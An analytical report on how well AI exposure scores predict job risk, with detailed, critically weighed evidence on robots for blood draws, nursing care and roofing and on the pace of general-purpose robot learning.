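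They also warn against assuming that low-scoring jobs are safe. The reports given to their models came mainly from business and technology outlets, which cover office work far better than physical work. A low score for a physical job means the models found no documented way for current AI to halve the time of most of its tasks, which is weaker than evidence that none exists.

Human ratings are also an unreliable standard for judging the models. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) split human raters into two random halves and compared the halves' average ratings of 237 occupations. After a standard correction for the smaller groups, the reliability of the ratings was only 0.093 for single occupations and 0.731 for broad families of jobs, where 1 would mean no random error. The estimate for single occupations is uncertain, but it suggests that these raters could tell groups of jobs apart but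 could hardly rank individual occupations. We can have some confidence that construction scores below office work, but almost none in the order of two neighboring manual jobs.

The measures could also agree because they all reflect something simpler than AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* argues that the scores by Felten and by Eloundou and their colleagues largely capture how much thinking a job involves, while Webb's patent-based measure does not. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) cites research by Lambert and Schindler that found it hard to separate a job's exposure to language models from whether it can be done remotely. In their data, remote work explained a decline in early-career hiring that others might have attributed to AI.

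This criticism is mostly correct for roofers, but it only partly weakens the scores, because whether a job is desk work still affects how much of it a language model can do.

In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin advises continuing to use exposure measures but publishing a range of estimates. For paralegals, the range would run from the bottom of the scale almost to the top. For roofers it would be narrow, because only about a tenth of their tasks are exposed to AI even in the generous expert ratings. A narrow range shows that the measures agree, but they could all still be wrong about what will happen to the job. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out that nobody can yet compare these predictions with evidence, so there is no way to know whether the scores are correct.

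### Automation without a chatbot

Water treatment operators and bridge tenders are the clearest examples of what a chatbot score leaves out. Both score 0.000 on the Microsoft scale. The United States has about 120,700 water and wastewater plant operators and about 3,500 operators of movable bridges and canal locks.

Both jobs already involve some automation. In a modern treatment plant, sensors track flow and water quality, and a control system adjusts pumps, valves and chemical doses while an operator supervises. Some movable bridges have cameras and remote controls, so one tender can open several from a single room. Systems like these existed long before chatbots. If a city used them to run its plant with fewer operators, the occupation's AI applicability score would stay at zero, because the score is based on people's conversations with Copilot.

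The gap follows from the kind of work people use a chatbot for. Tomlinson and colleagues found three broad groups of activities that are much more common in the workforce than in Copilot conversations: physical work, monitoring, and guiding people or machines. They describe all three as poorly suited to a chatbot. But industrial control systems monitor equipment and control machines, so an occupation that consists mainly of such work can score zero and still be a good candidate for automation.

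Andrej Karpathy's job market website makes the restriction to software explicit. He calls his measure "Digital AI Exposure" and instructs the language model to judge a job mainly by whether its product is digital. A job that can be done entirely from a home office should score at least 7 out of 10. His examples include roofers at 0 or 1, plumbers and dental hygienists at 2 or 3, registered nurses at 4 or 5, and paralegals at 8 or 9.

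The instructions also cover how much AI will reshape an occupation, including by making workers so productive that employers need fewer of them. That question requires a forecast and is much broader than whether a language model can speed up a task. On this broader question, the low score for roofers is right only as long as there are no capable robots for AI to control.

Karpathy invites visitors to replace his instructions with their own and suggests exposure to humanoid robots as one possibility. The job descriptions would stay the same, but the instructions could no longer define roofers as the example of minimal exposure, and their score would depend on what robots can do on a roof.

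## How close are machines built to draw blood, care for patients and lay roofs?

No machine can do the whole job of a phlebotomist, a nursing assistant or a roofer. But one machine can now draw blood, and the FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the US, authorized it on August 19. In nursing care, the robots in regular use mostly carry supplies or monitor patients, and robots that can turn a person in bed are still prototypes. Roofing robots have driven nails and laid shingles, but on simple surfaces.

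The evidence is much better for blood draws than for the other two jobs, because companies that make blood-drawing machines have to run trials and satisfy a regulator. Companies that make roofing robots can just publish a video.

### Why a vein is hard to hit

A phlebotomist has to guide a needle into a vein a few millimeters wide, often without seeing it. The vein's depth and direction differ from arm to arm. It can roll away from the needle, an artery may be close by, and the patient may flinch.

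Trained people are very good at drawing blood. An epocrates synopsis for clinicians, *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), gives a published range of 93 to 97 percent for first-attempt success among US phlebotomists, falling to between 75 and 85 percent in patients with difficult veins. A director at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago told CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, that the overall rate there is about 92 percent (Albert, 2025). A robot therefore has little room to beat people on ordinary arms, but more with patients whose veins lie deep, for example because of obesity.

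### The first trials

Engineers at Rutgers University ran the first human trial of an automated device for drawing blood, using it on 31 people (Leipheimer, Balter and colleagues, 2019, *First-in-human evaluation of a hand-held automated venipuncture device*). The device locates the vessel with ultrasound and calculates where the needle should go in. Leipheimer told CLN Stat, a laboratory medicine newsletter, that force sensors along the needle detect when it has pierced the vessel wall. A person still holds the device against the arm and supervises.

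The robot succeeded in 87 percent of all participants and in 97 percent of the 25 with easy veins, which implies that it worked only about half the time on the other six. Rutgers' announcement, *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device*, describes the robot as performing as well as people or better. That is generous for a trial this small, in which two more successes would have moved the overall rate from below the usual human range to inside it.

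*Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, a survey of nursing robots, mistakenly gives 87 percent as the success rate for difficult veins. That was the overall rate, and the rate for difficult veins was far lower.

In a much larger study, *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot and its assessment*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2023) followed a robot called MagicNurse at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai from September 2021 to August 2022. It finds veins with near-infrared and visible light, without ultrasound. Of the 6,255 patients who agreed to use it, 164 had tattoos or scars that ruled them out, 75 changed their minds, and the robot rejected 50. It succeeded with 94.3 percent of the remaining 5,966, or 90 percent of everyone who had agreed.

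MagicNurse was also slow. In a separate test, 154 volunteers each had four tubes drawn by the robot and four by a nurse. The robot took 205 seconds on average and the nurses took 52. But the robot filled every tube properly, while the nurses underfilled 60 of 616. Ninety volunteers found the robot less painful, and 17 found the nurse less painful. Some of the study's authors worked for the robot's manufacturer.

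A large hospital was using a robot for ordinary blood draws five years before the United States authorized one. Neither robotic blood drawing nor a success rate of about 94 percent is new.

### What Aletta does

The machine the FDA authorized is Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro. It does the whole blood draw in an outpatient collection center without anyone touching the patient's arm.

First, a member of staff labels the tubes and loads them in the right order. The patient places an arm in the device, and the patient or the supervisor presses a button. The device uses near-infrared light to build a model of the arm and find a starting place for the ultrasound probe. The ultrasound then measures the depth, width and direction of possible veins. Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow, checks that the chosen vessel isn't an artery. Throughout, the device sprays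 alcohol on the skin to disinfect it and let the ultrasound work.

If no vein meets its criteria, Aletta stops and a phlebotomist takes over. Otherwise it applies a tourniquet, inserts the needle, fills and mixes the tubes, disposes of the needle and puts on a bandage. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw ends.

Aletta differs from the Shanghai robot mainly in using ultrasound. Giesen (2026), who led the Aletta trial and is also Vitestro's chief medical officer, explains in *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* that near-infrared light alone can't show deeper veins. A device without ultrasound, he says, would have to turn away many patients with obesity or difficult veins, whose veins phlebotomists most often miss.

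### How good the results are

The trial took place in 2025 at three Dutch outpatient departments. Aletta examined 1,743 patients, found no suitable vein in 110, and inserted a needle in the other 1,633. It drew blood on the first attempt in 94.5 percent of those 1,633 patients. The rate was 92.7 percent in patients who described their own veins as difficult and 97.4 percent in patients with obesity. Adverse events, all mild, occurred in 0.6 percent of draws. Most were vasovagal reactions, which make people feel faint.

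The FDA concluded that Aletta does as well as trained phlebotomists or better "when it proceeds with a stick". But Aletta can skip a patient with a difficult arm, while a phlebotomist usually has to try anyway, and the published human rates include those attempts. If we count the 110 patients it skipped, Aletta collected blood from 88.5 percent of patients, which is below the human range.

The 88.5 percent figure understates how useful the robot would be in a hospital, though, because the patients it doesn't stick go to a phlebotomist. If phlebotomists succeed on the first try with 80 percent of those patients, a typical rate for difficult veins, together they and the robot would succeed on the first try with about 93.6 percent of all patients. Patients would then be no worse off than they are now.

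The 92.7 percent rate for difficult veins, which looks like Aletta's greatest advantage over people, has the same weakness. The 110 left out of the count may include the most difficult arms, and omitting those would inflate the robot's rate. A fair test would randomly assign patients to the robot or a phlebotomist and count everyone. Vitestro's trial, which industry funded, had no such comparison group and instead compared Aletta's results with published rates for phlebotomists. The trial also excluded people with scars, bruising or tattoos at the elbow, according to its registry entry, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023). The clinical data that the FDA reviewed are not yet public, according to epocrates.

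Vitestro's early figures for its blood-drawing robot were better than the ones it eventually published. In 2025 it presented a 99 percent first-attempt success rate for patients with difficult veins, and damaged red blood cells in fewer than 0.1 percent of samples, as Albert reported. The published paper gives 92.7 percent and 0.3 percent, which are still good results. The success rate fell most for patients with difficult veins, whom a robot could help most. The overall rate barely changed from the 95 percent that HLTH Community's *AI, Robot* (2024) reported for 609 participants in an earlier phase.

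Ninety percent of patients said the device hurt about as much as a manual draw or less, and 18 percent would prefer a person next time. Giesen also cites a Mayo Clinic study in which 86 percent of US outpatients were willing to use the device. But the device only scanned their arms and never inserted a needle, so the study is little evidence of how Americans will react to having it draw their blood.

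### What the phlebotomist still does

Aletta draws blood, the task that most clearly made phlebotomy a hands-on occupation, but people still do much of the rest. They identify the patient, label and load the tubes, start each session, check that the tubes are full and in order, clean the machine between patients and respond to its alerts. They also draw blood themselves when the robot does not proceed or the patient prefers a person. The authorization covers only adults in outpatient settings, and the machine is too large to take from room to room for hospital inpatients. Blood donation, which accounts for several of the tasks O*NET lists for phlebotomists, is so far only a possible future use.

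Some of these limits may be temporary. Vitestro plans to connect Aletta to laboratories' computer systems so it can confirm the patient's identity and the order of the tubes, and to add sensors that check how full each tube is. Northwestern's director would also like the machine to choose the tubes itself and send them to the laboratory by pneumatic tube. These are ordinary software and engineering problems, and Vitestro's North American commercial chief describes the needle as the difficult part. His claim is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in making it.

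One phlebotomist may supervise up to three machines, but a blood collection center could probably cut its staff by much less than two-thirds. An Aletta draw takes about two and a half minutes, and the supervisor is free for most of that time. But drawing blood by hand is already a short part of the visit, since the Shanghai nurses needed only 52 seconds for four tubes. Suppose that greeting and identifying a patient, labeling the tubes and checking them take three minutes, with or without a robot. Each patient then takes nearly four minutes of a phlebotomist's time by hand and three minutes plus cleaning with robots, a saving of less than a quarter.

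The three-minute figure is an assumption. The saving would be larger if US phlebotomists draw blood more slowly than the nurses in Shanghai, or if software takes over the labeling. Nobody has published a measurement from a center where one person runs three machines. The Mayo Clinic's planned study probably won't provide one, because the clinic expects to assign one supervisor to each device.

Giesen compares the arrangement to a supermarket with both self-service and staffed checkouts. Some phlebotomists would draw blood by hand while others watched the machines, reassured patients and helped them use the equipment. If he is right, the job will involve less physical work and consist mostly of talking, checking and watching. Those tasks look more exposed to AI software than drawing blood does, so a robot could raise phlebotomists' exposure scores even though the scores don't count robots.

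### Where Aletta is in use

Aletta was cleared for sale first in the European Union, where it received its CE mark on August 28, 2024. Vitestro limited the first year's release to a small number of hospitals, according to Medtech Insight's *Bleep Bloop Blood*.

Later accounts of Aletta's use don't fit together well. In July 2025 the company told Albert that Aletta had done more than 6,000 draws and was in routine use in several European countries. Hospitals that had contracted for it or were using it included five Dutch institutions and Odense University Hospital in Denmark. Nine months later, ICT&health's *Blood sampling at Dutch hospital gets a helping hand from Aletta* (2026) described the device as rotating between the four Dutch institutions that had helped develop it. One of them, St. Antonius Hospital, expected to put two machines into regular use in 2027 and three more later. In August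 2026 the trade publication Medical Design & Development still described its status in Europe as "clinical and pre-commercial use" in *FDA Approves World's First Robotic Blood Draw Device*.

The hospital's account is probably more reliable, since St. Antonius knows whether it has its own machine. So two years after European approval, Aletta was still mostly a device under study.

In the United States, Vitestro plans another trial at several hospitals before it starts selling its robot. In 2025 it hoped to start the trial in early 2027 and run it for about five months, so routine American use is unlikely before late 2027 even without delays. Funding doesn't seem to be an obstacle. MedTech Dive reports that the company raised $70 million in March 2026 from investors including the Mayo Clinic and the venture arm of Labcorp, a laboratory company that employs phlebotomists. The FDA reviewed the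 robot through its De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and set requirements that competitors' blood-drawing robots can meet through a simpler review.

The argument for taking low exposure scores at face value depends on robots staying rare in these jobs for five years. For phlebotomy, that is now the weakest premise. Hundreds of American outpatient centers could plausibly have a blood-drawing robot by 2031, though it is also plausible that they won't, given how slowly Aletta has moved from approval to use in the country where it was invented.

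### Why caring for a patient is harder

Aletta works on one forearm, which the patient has placed in the required position, and it can leave the blood draw to somebody else if conditions are unsuitable. A nursing assistant has to handle a patient's whole body, and the patient may be heavy, stiff, in pain or confused. The assistant also can't send a patient who needs the toilet to somebody else when conditions are unsuitable.

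Lifting patients is hard because they move. A person who could stand yesterday may buckle today, and may grab the nearest arm on the way down. The nursing assistant has to give enough support to prevent a fall without using so much force that it bruises an old person or tears their skin. Washing requires reaching folds of wet skin without hurting or chilling the patient, and feeding requires noticing whether they have swallowed the last mouthful. Toileting combines most of these problems, because the assistant has to get the patient up, across a small room, undressed, seated, clean and dressed again, often in a hurry, without humiliating them.

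Hospitals and nursing homes have used slings and powered hoists to help lift patients for decades, but a worker has to fit the sling, steer the hoist and steady the patient. A small tabletop feeding arm called Obi spoons food from bowls to the mouth of a person who can't use their hands. Someone has to prepare the food and set up the arm, and the user has to be able to operate a switch and swallow safely, which rules out many nursing home residents.

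### Robots that carry and robots that touch

Most robots that the news calls nursing robots never touch a patient. ICT&health's *Logistics robot lightens workload in Dutch hospital* (2024) describes Swiftbot, a robot used at St. Antonius, the hospital that helped develop Aletta. Swiftbot makes a fixed round three times a day to collect tissue samples for the pathology department. An employee puts the sample in, and the robot drives to the next clinic.

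Moxi, from the Texas company Diligent Robotics, does similar work in American hospitals. The robot has wheels and one arm, and it fetches medicines, supplies and laboratory samples. Nurabot, which the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn developed with Kawasaki Heavy Industries, also makes deliveries and began testing at a hospital in Taichung in 2025. By Foxconn's own estimate, it could cut nurses' workload by up to 30 percent.

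Delivery robots save hospital staff some walking, but fetching things is a small part of a nursing assistant's job and the part most like warehouse work. A hospital that bought a fleet of these robots could still need as many people as before to get patients out of bed.

Robots that can move patients have been demonstrated for years. In 2015 the Japanese research institute Riken presented Robear, a robot with padded arms and a bear's face that could lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair. It never became a product. Its best-known successor is AIREC, a humanoid of about 150 kilograms from Waseda University in Tokyo. In a demonstration for Reuters in early 2025, AIREC put one hand on the knee and the other on the shoulder of a man lying on his back, then rolled him onto his side, as a carer does to change a diaper or prevent bedsores. The project's leader expected such robots to be ready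 for care facilities in about 2030.

AIREC rolled a cooperative man onto his side, which is a real nursing task, but one demonstration doesn't establish a success rate or an injury rate. It also didn't test the robot on a frail patient with dementia who didn't want to be rolled. AIREC has no data comparable to the results from more than 1,600 needle insertions that Aletta had when the FDA authorized it.

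Dressing is one of the few care tasks for which researchers have published results from a reasonable number of robot trials. In *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023), Wang, Sun and colleagues had a robot arm pull sleeves onto 17 people in 510 trials. On average, the sleeve covered 86 percent of the length of the person's arm. That is impressive for a robot, because cloth is notoriously hard to handle. But a person would have to finish pulling up any sleeve that stopped short of the shoulder, and the participants held their arms still.

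### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidized care robots for years because it has many old people and too few carers. That makes it a good place to study how robots affect staffing. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, does this using a 2017 survey of nursing homes.

Homes that are well run or desperate for staff may be more likely to buy robots, and either trait affects hiring by itself, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. The economists instead compared homes using differences in subsidies between prefectures, because more generous subsidies led more homes to buy robots for reasons unrelated to their own staffing. The method fails if prefectures with unusual labor markets also chose unusual subsidies, which is hard to rule out completely.

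Nursing homes that adopted robots employed more people, with the increase among care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. They also had less trouble keeping staff. Monthly pay for regular nurses fell, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter burden, such as fewer night shifts.

In a later paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), the same three economists followed nursing homes over time and examined each type of robot separately. Robot adoption was again associated with higher employment and better retention, most strongly for monitoring robots, which are mostly sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or stops breathing normally. Homes that adopted robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer bedsores among residents.

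The care robots examined in these studies didn't destroy jobs, and the studies are often cited as evidence that care robots in general don't. But a bed sensor can't replace the person who answers the alarm. Machines that could reliably wash and lift residents might affect staffing very differently, but researchers can't study this yet because no nursing home has had such machines. Japan's shortage of carers also matters, because a home with unfilled vacancies has little reason to use a robot to cut staff.

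Nursing homes that have tried machines that touch residents have had less encouraging results. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese nursing home for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) and watched the staff try a lifting robot called Hug. They gave it up within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and only a few residents could use it comfortably. This was a single home, but the complaint about time will be familiar to anyone who has worked with a hoist.

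### Why roofs are hard

Roofers work outdoors on slopes, high enough that a fall can kill them. The surface may be wet, icy or hot enough to soften asphalt. Most residential jobs are replacements, so the crew has to tear off the old shingles before it can see whether the boards underneath are rotten. Chimneys, vents, skylights and the valleys where two slopes meet need cut pieces and flashing, and a mistake at any of them lets in water.

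Between those obstacles the work is very regular. Shingles are the same size, they go down in straight overlapping rows, and each one gets nails in prescribed places. Engineers have focused on automating this part.

In *Nailed It* (2019), Romano and colleagues at the University of Michigan fitted an eight-rotor drone with an ordinary nail gun and flew it over a model roof with an adjustable slope. The drone stayed level by itself while pressing the gun against the shingle hard enough to fire, and it put nails within the three-centimeter strip where they have to go. But the roof was only a mock-up, and nailing is the fastest part of the job for a person with the same nail gun.

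Renovate Robotics, a startup in New York, has gone further with Rufus, a machine that moves across the roof, placing asphalt shingles and nailing them down. The company presented it as a prototype in 2023, and the claims about its speed and safety come from the company. No agency like the FDA requires a trial before a roofing machine goes on sale, so companies can start selling one more easily, but it is harder for anyone else to know how well it works.

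Even a perfect version of Rufus would need a crew to get it onto the roof, tear off the old shingles, repair the boards, fit the flashing and finish the edges. Setting it up might be worthwhile on a large, plain roof, but probably not on a small one with dormers and two chimneys, where the machine would spend most of its time near features that workers have to finish by hand.

Commercial roofs are easier for machines. Many are nearly flat, and roofers cover them with wide plastic sheets whose seams they seal with hot air. Self-propelled welders, which roll along a seam at a steady speed and temperature, are standard equipment. A roofer walks behind to steer and check the weld. These machines are not usually called robots, but they automate much of the seam sealing. Roofers still do the corners, pipes and drains by hand.

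### Which part of each job is closest

| Job | Part closest to automation | Stage reached | Main obstacles to going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlebotomist | Routine draws from adult outpatients | Authorized in the EU and US, little regular use | Inpatients, unsuitable veins, labeling and cleaning |
| Nursing assistant | Watching residents at night and fetching supplies | In regular use | Lifting, washing and toileting frail people |
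| Roofer | Sealing seams on flat roofs and nailing shingles on plain slopes | Seam welders in regular use, shingle robots at prototype stage | Tear-off, rotten boards, flashing and irregular roofs |

Phlebotomy, the smallest of the three occupations, is the only one in which a machine has done the hardest physical task about as well as a trained person. In nursing assistance, by far the largest, the machines in use so far mostly do the tasks that involve the least physical contact.

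All the machines with good results avoid variety in some way. Aletta rejects unsuitable arms, Swiftbot follows a fixed route, and a seam welder needs a flat roof. Nursing assistants and roofers spend much of their day on the cases such machines exclude, so a better single-purpose machine will give them only limited help. Taking over the rest of their work would require a robot that can handle unfamiliar patients or roofs.

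## How fast are general-purpose robots learning manual work?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This pattern, which researchers call Moravec's paradox, still fits the exposure scores, which are high for translators and low for roofers.

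Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, walking and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those skills until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so we find it hard. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, added that we are least aware of what our minds do best. This was a serious problem when engineers wrote a robot's rules by hand, because a nursing assistant can't say exactly how she tightens her grip when a patient sways. Robots can now learn such skills without explicit rules, but only from a great many examples.

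The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. He thinks it seems true because researchers overlook the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. In a December 2025 post called *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, Physical Intelligence, a startup that develops AI models for robots, reported solving a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by giving its latest model extra training on them. Even if Moravec was right about the past, his paradox gives no rate of improvement, so it is a poor basis for a five-year forecast.

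### From camera images to movement

Most general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs commands for the robot's joints. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can tell a towel from a pillowcase. They then train it on recordings of robots at work until it can also control the robot's movements.

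A large model is too slow to correct a slipping grip, so the robot maker Figure split the job in two for *Helix*, its first model of this kind. A slow part interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part turns the result into movement commands 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure extended the fast part to control the whole body, from the legs to the individual fingers. The fast part receives images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, and the positions of the robot's joints.

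The model described in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) can receive an instruction, a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current step, and labels for how fast and how well to do the task. A second model generates the picture. Clumsy recordings would normally teach a robot to be clumsy, but if engineers label them as low quality, the model can learn from them and still aim for high quality when asked.

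### Why robot data are scarce

The most useful recordings come from remote control. An operator steers the robot through a task while a computer stores the camera footage and the movement of each joint. Every hour of data takes an hour of the operator's time and an hour on a robot, and the operator needs practice. In one π0.7 experiment, the operators averaged 375 hours of experience.

Developers could train language models on text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had been recording the joint angles and grip forces involved in chores such as laundry. For π0.5, its model from April 2025, Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of recordings from the kind of mobile robot it was testing, equal to ten weeks of full-time work for one operator. The company added data from other sources. On tasks similar to those in its training, the model followed 86 percent of instructions.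 That fell to 66 percent when the developers left out recordings from stationary robots in many different homes, and to 74 percent when they instead left out an older collection from other types of robot.

Training robots in simulation is much cheaper than training them in the real world. Figure trained Helix 02's lowest layer of control, which keeps the robot balanced, in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The engineers varied the simulated conditions so widely that the real robot's conditions fell within the range covered in training. This works well for walking, because a simulator can calculate the physics of a stiff leg on a floor quite accurately, but wet cloth and human skin are much harder to simulate.

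The newest source of training data is recordings of people. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, to collect data on everyday life, and reported that its robots had learned to find their way through cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. According to *Figure租了30套房* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, Figure's dataset of human behavior, Index, now grows by about 35 minutes every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. At that rate, Index gains as many hours in less than twelve minutes as π0.5 had from its mobile robots, but a recording of a person doesn't contain the commands that would make a robot do the same thing.

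### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure directly tested whether human recordings help a robot. In September 2026 it published results for a new model, Helix 2.5, from 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had practiced folding towels, tidying toys and making beds elsewhere, but it had no recordings from these homes, and its training for the tasks had not included these towels, toys or bedding. Figure ran every test with two versions of the model, which had the same design and the same training on the three tasks, but only one had first learned from Index.

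Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Helix 2.5*, lists the number of successes in 140 attempts at each task:

| Task | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |

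Overall, success rose from 8 percent to 56 percent. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, and it gave no credit for a half-made bed. These rules are strict for a company testing its own product, and the comparison is good because only one thing changed.

The robot did worst with the toys mainly because there were so many of them. If its chance of success is the same for each toy, finishing 40 percent of rooms with about 14 toys each means it failed on roughly one toy in 16. To finish 95 percent of rooms, it could fail on only about one in 270. A robot can therefore look competent in a short video and still fail most of the time at a job with many steps.

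It is also slow. In Figure's demonstration, four towels took more than five minutes, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *Figure新模型来了* (2026). Most people would need about a minute. Tidying a room took around a minute and a half, much closer to human speed. In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two of Figure's robots had already reset a bedroom together in under two minutes, but that older model relied on recordings from the place where it worked, so the recent progress is mostly in coping with unfamiliar places.

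### New tasks and paying customers

Physical Intelligence has concentrated on tasks its robots have never practiced. When the researchers asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. They found only two of the company's own recordings involving an air fryer in its training data, plus some from a public dataset. The robot did much better when a person talked it through each step. Business Ghana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes one of the researchers, Shi, on an early version of the experiment that succeeded 5 percent of the time. Spending half an hour rewording the instructions raised that to 95 percent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a robot on the job, but a robot's success can also depend on how well its future supervisors word their instructions, a skill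 they don't have yet.

The same model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced operators did about as well on their first try with those arms. The arms are awkward to use and the operators would presumably have improved with practice, so the result doesn't show that the model can match people folding shirts by hand.

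Some customers already use the company's models. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot at a laundry worked without human help 92 percent of the time, and that another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. If the 92 percent refers to working time, somebody had to help the laundry robot for nearly five minutes of every hour. The company that runs the packing robot keeps a remote team to intervene when it gets stuck. Few developers publish figures like these, which are more useful for a jobs forecast than a success rate on a chosen task because an employer has to pay for the help too.

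Google DeepMind has moved quickly as well. In July 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) introduced a single model that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. Constantin's *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026) reported that dexterity still lagged. Just over three months later, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a successor with better dexterity, reliability and safety. General-purpose AI models are also becoming good at running robots. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, call this ability astonishing. If they are right, each new chatbot model could directly improve robots, and progress would be faster than robot data alone would suggest.

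### What independent tests find

Developers choose the tasks, objects and videos they present, so independent tests are important, and their results are less flattering. *RoboLab* (2026) tested general-purpose models on a set of simulated tasks and found low success overall, even where a model made some progress. Success fell as tasks got longer, as expected from the arithmetic for Figure's toys. Results also varied with the wording of the instruction for the same task.

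*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that general-purpose robot models usually cope better with a change of lighting or background than with a moved camera or a different starting position. This is a problem for care work, because patients don't all lie in bed the same way. The paper also points out that benchmarks test whether a robot can handle new conditions, but not its repeatability, speed or safety, which a nursing home would want to know about before using a robot with residents.

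Models can also pass some simulated tests easily by memorizing them. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites newer versions of one popular test that were designed to prevent this. Simulated tests can also understate a model's ability, because a model trained on real camera images may do badly on artificial ones. Models also improve so fast that a test from April 2026 is already a little old. Still, no independent group has repeated anything like Figure's test in 30 homes, so the 56 percent is best treated as a good result from a company with a stake in it.

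### How many robots, and at what price

Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, according to Rachman and colleagues, who cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and just over 38,000 in the year so far, as reported by the industry site HumanoidMegaHub. Unless the two forecasters count differently, fourth-quarter shipments would have to be nearly three times those of the third quarter to reach the projection. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, which suggests that many of these robots are used partly for display.

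The best-documented industrial job for a general-purpose robot is at a BMW plant in South Carolina. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's previous robot spent ten months in 2025 positioning sheet-metal parts for welding there. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. This was real production work, but every part had a known shape and went to a known place.

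Warehouses are the next large customers. Agility Robotics has contracts for 1,000 of its Digit robots at $100,000 each per year for three years, according to a regulatory filing cited in Black's *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (2026). The rollout is due in the first half of 2027. One of the customers, the warehouse operator GXO, also has an agreement with Apptronik for up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

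At $100,000 a year, a robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours it works. Digit runs for 90 minutes and then charges for nine minutes. Allowing for charging time, it would cost about $12.50 per working hour if used around the clock all year, and about $53 if used for one eight-hour shift, five days a week. US nursing assistants earned about $19 an hour in 2024. A nursing home is open all night and could in principle spread the cost of a robot over three shifts. A roofing crew works in daylight and dry weather, so it would pay closer to the higher rate, and more than that in a wet month. These figures exclude the cost of supervision, and a robot half as fast as a person would cost twice as much for the same work.

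Homes are a harder market for robots. 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. According to Salvador, NEO comes with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise difficult tasks, so a person is doing some of the housework that looks automated. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Tesla will start shipping its Optimus humanoid in 2027.

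### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Optimists argue that robots will improve the way language models did, which got better at nearly everything, fairly predictably, as they were given more data and computing power. Figure says its results show the same kind of pattern for human recordings and robots, and it has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for Helix, as 华尔街见闻 reports. If performance keeps rising with data, and 35 minutes of data now arrive every second, then more time and money should fix most of the remaining failures.

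The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and ran MIT's main AI laboratory, disagrees. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which Tinelli recommends in *Robots That Work* to anyone building or investing in humanoids, he argued that companies are collecting the wrong data. People are good with their hands largely because of touch. A hand has thousands of sensors that register pressure, vibration and slip, and someone with numb fingertips struggles even to light a match. A video of a person buttoning a shirt shows where the fingers went but doesn't record what the person felt. Brooks says that speech and image recognition improved because engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and pictures, and that there is no comparable tradition for touch. He concludes that more video of the same kind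 would not produce dexterity.

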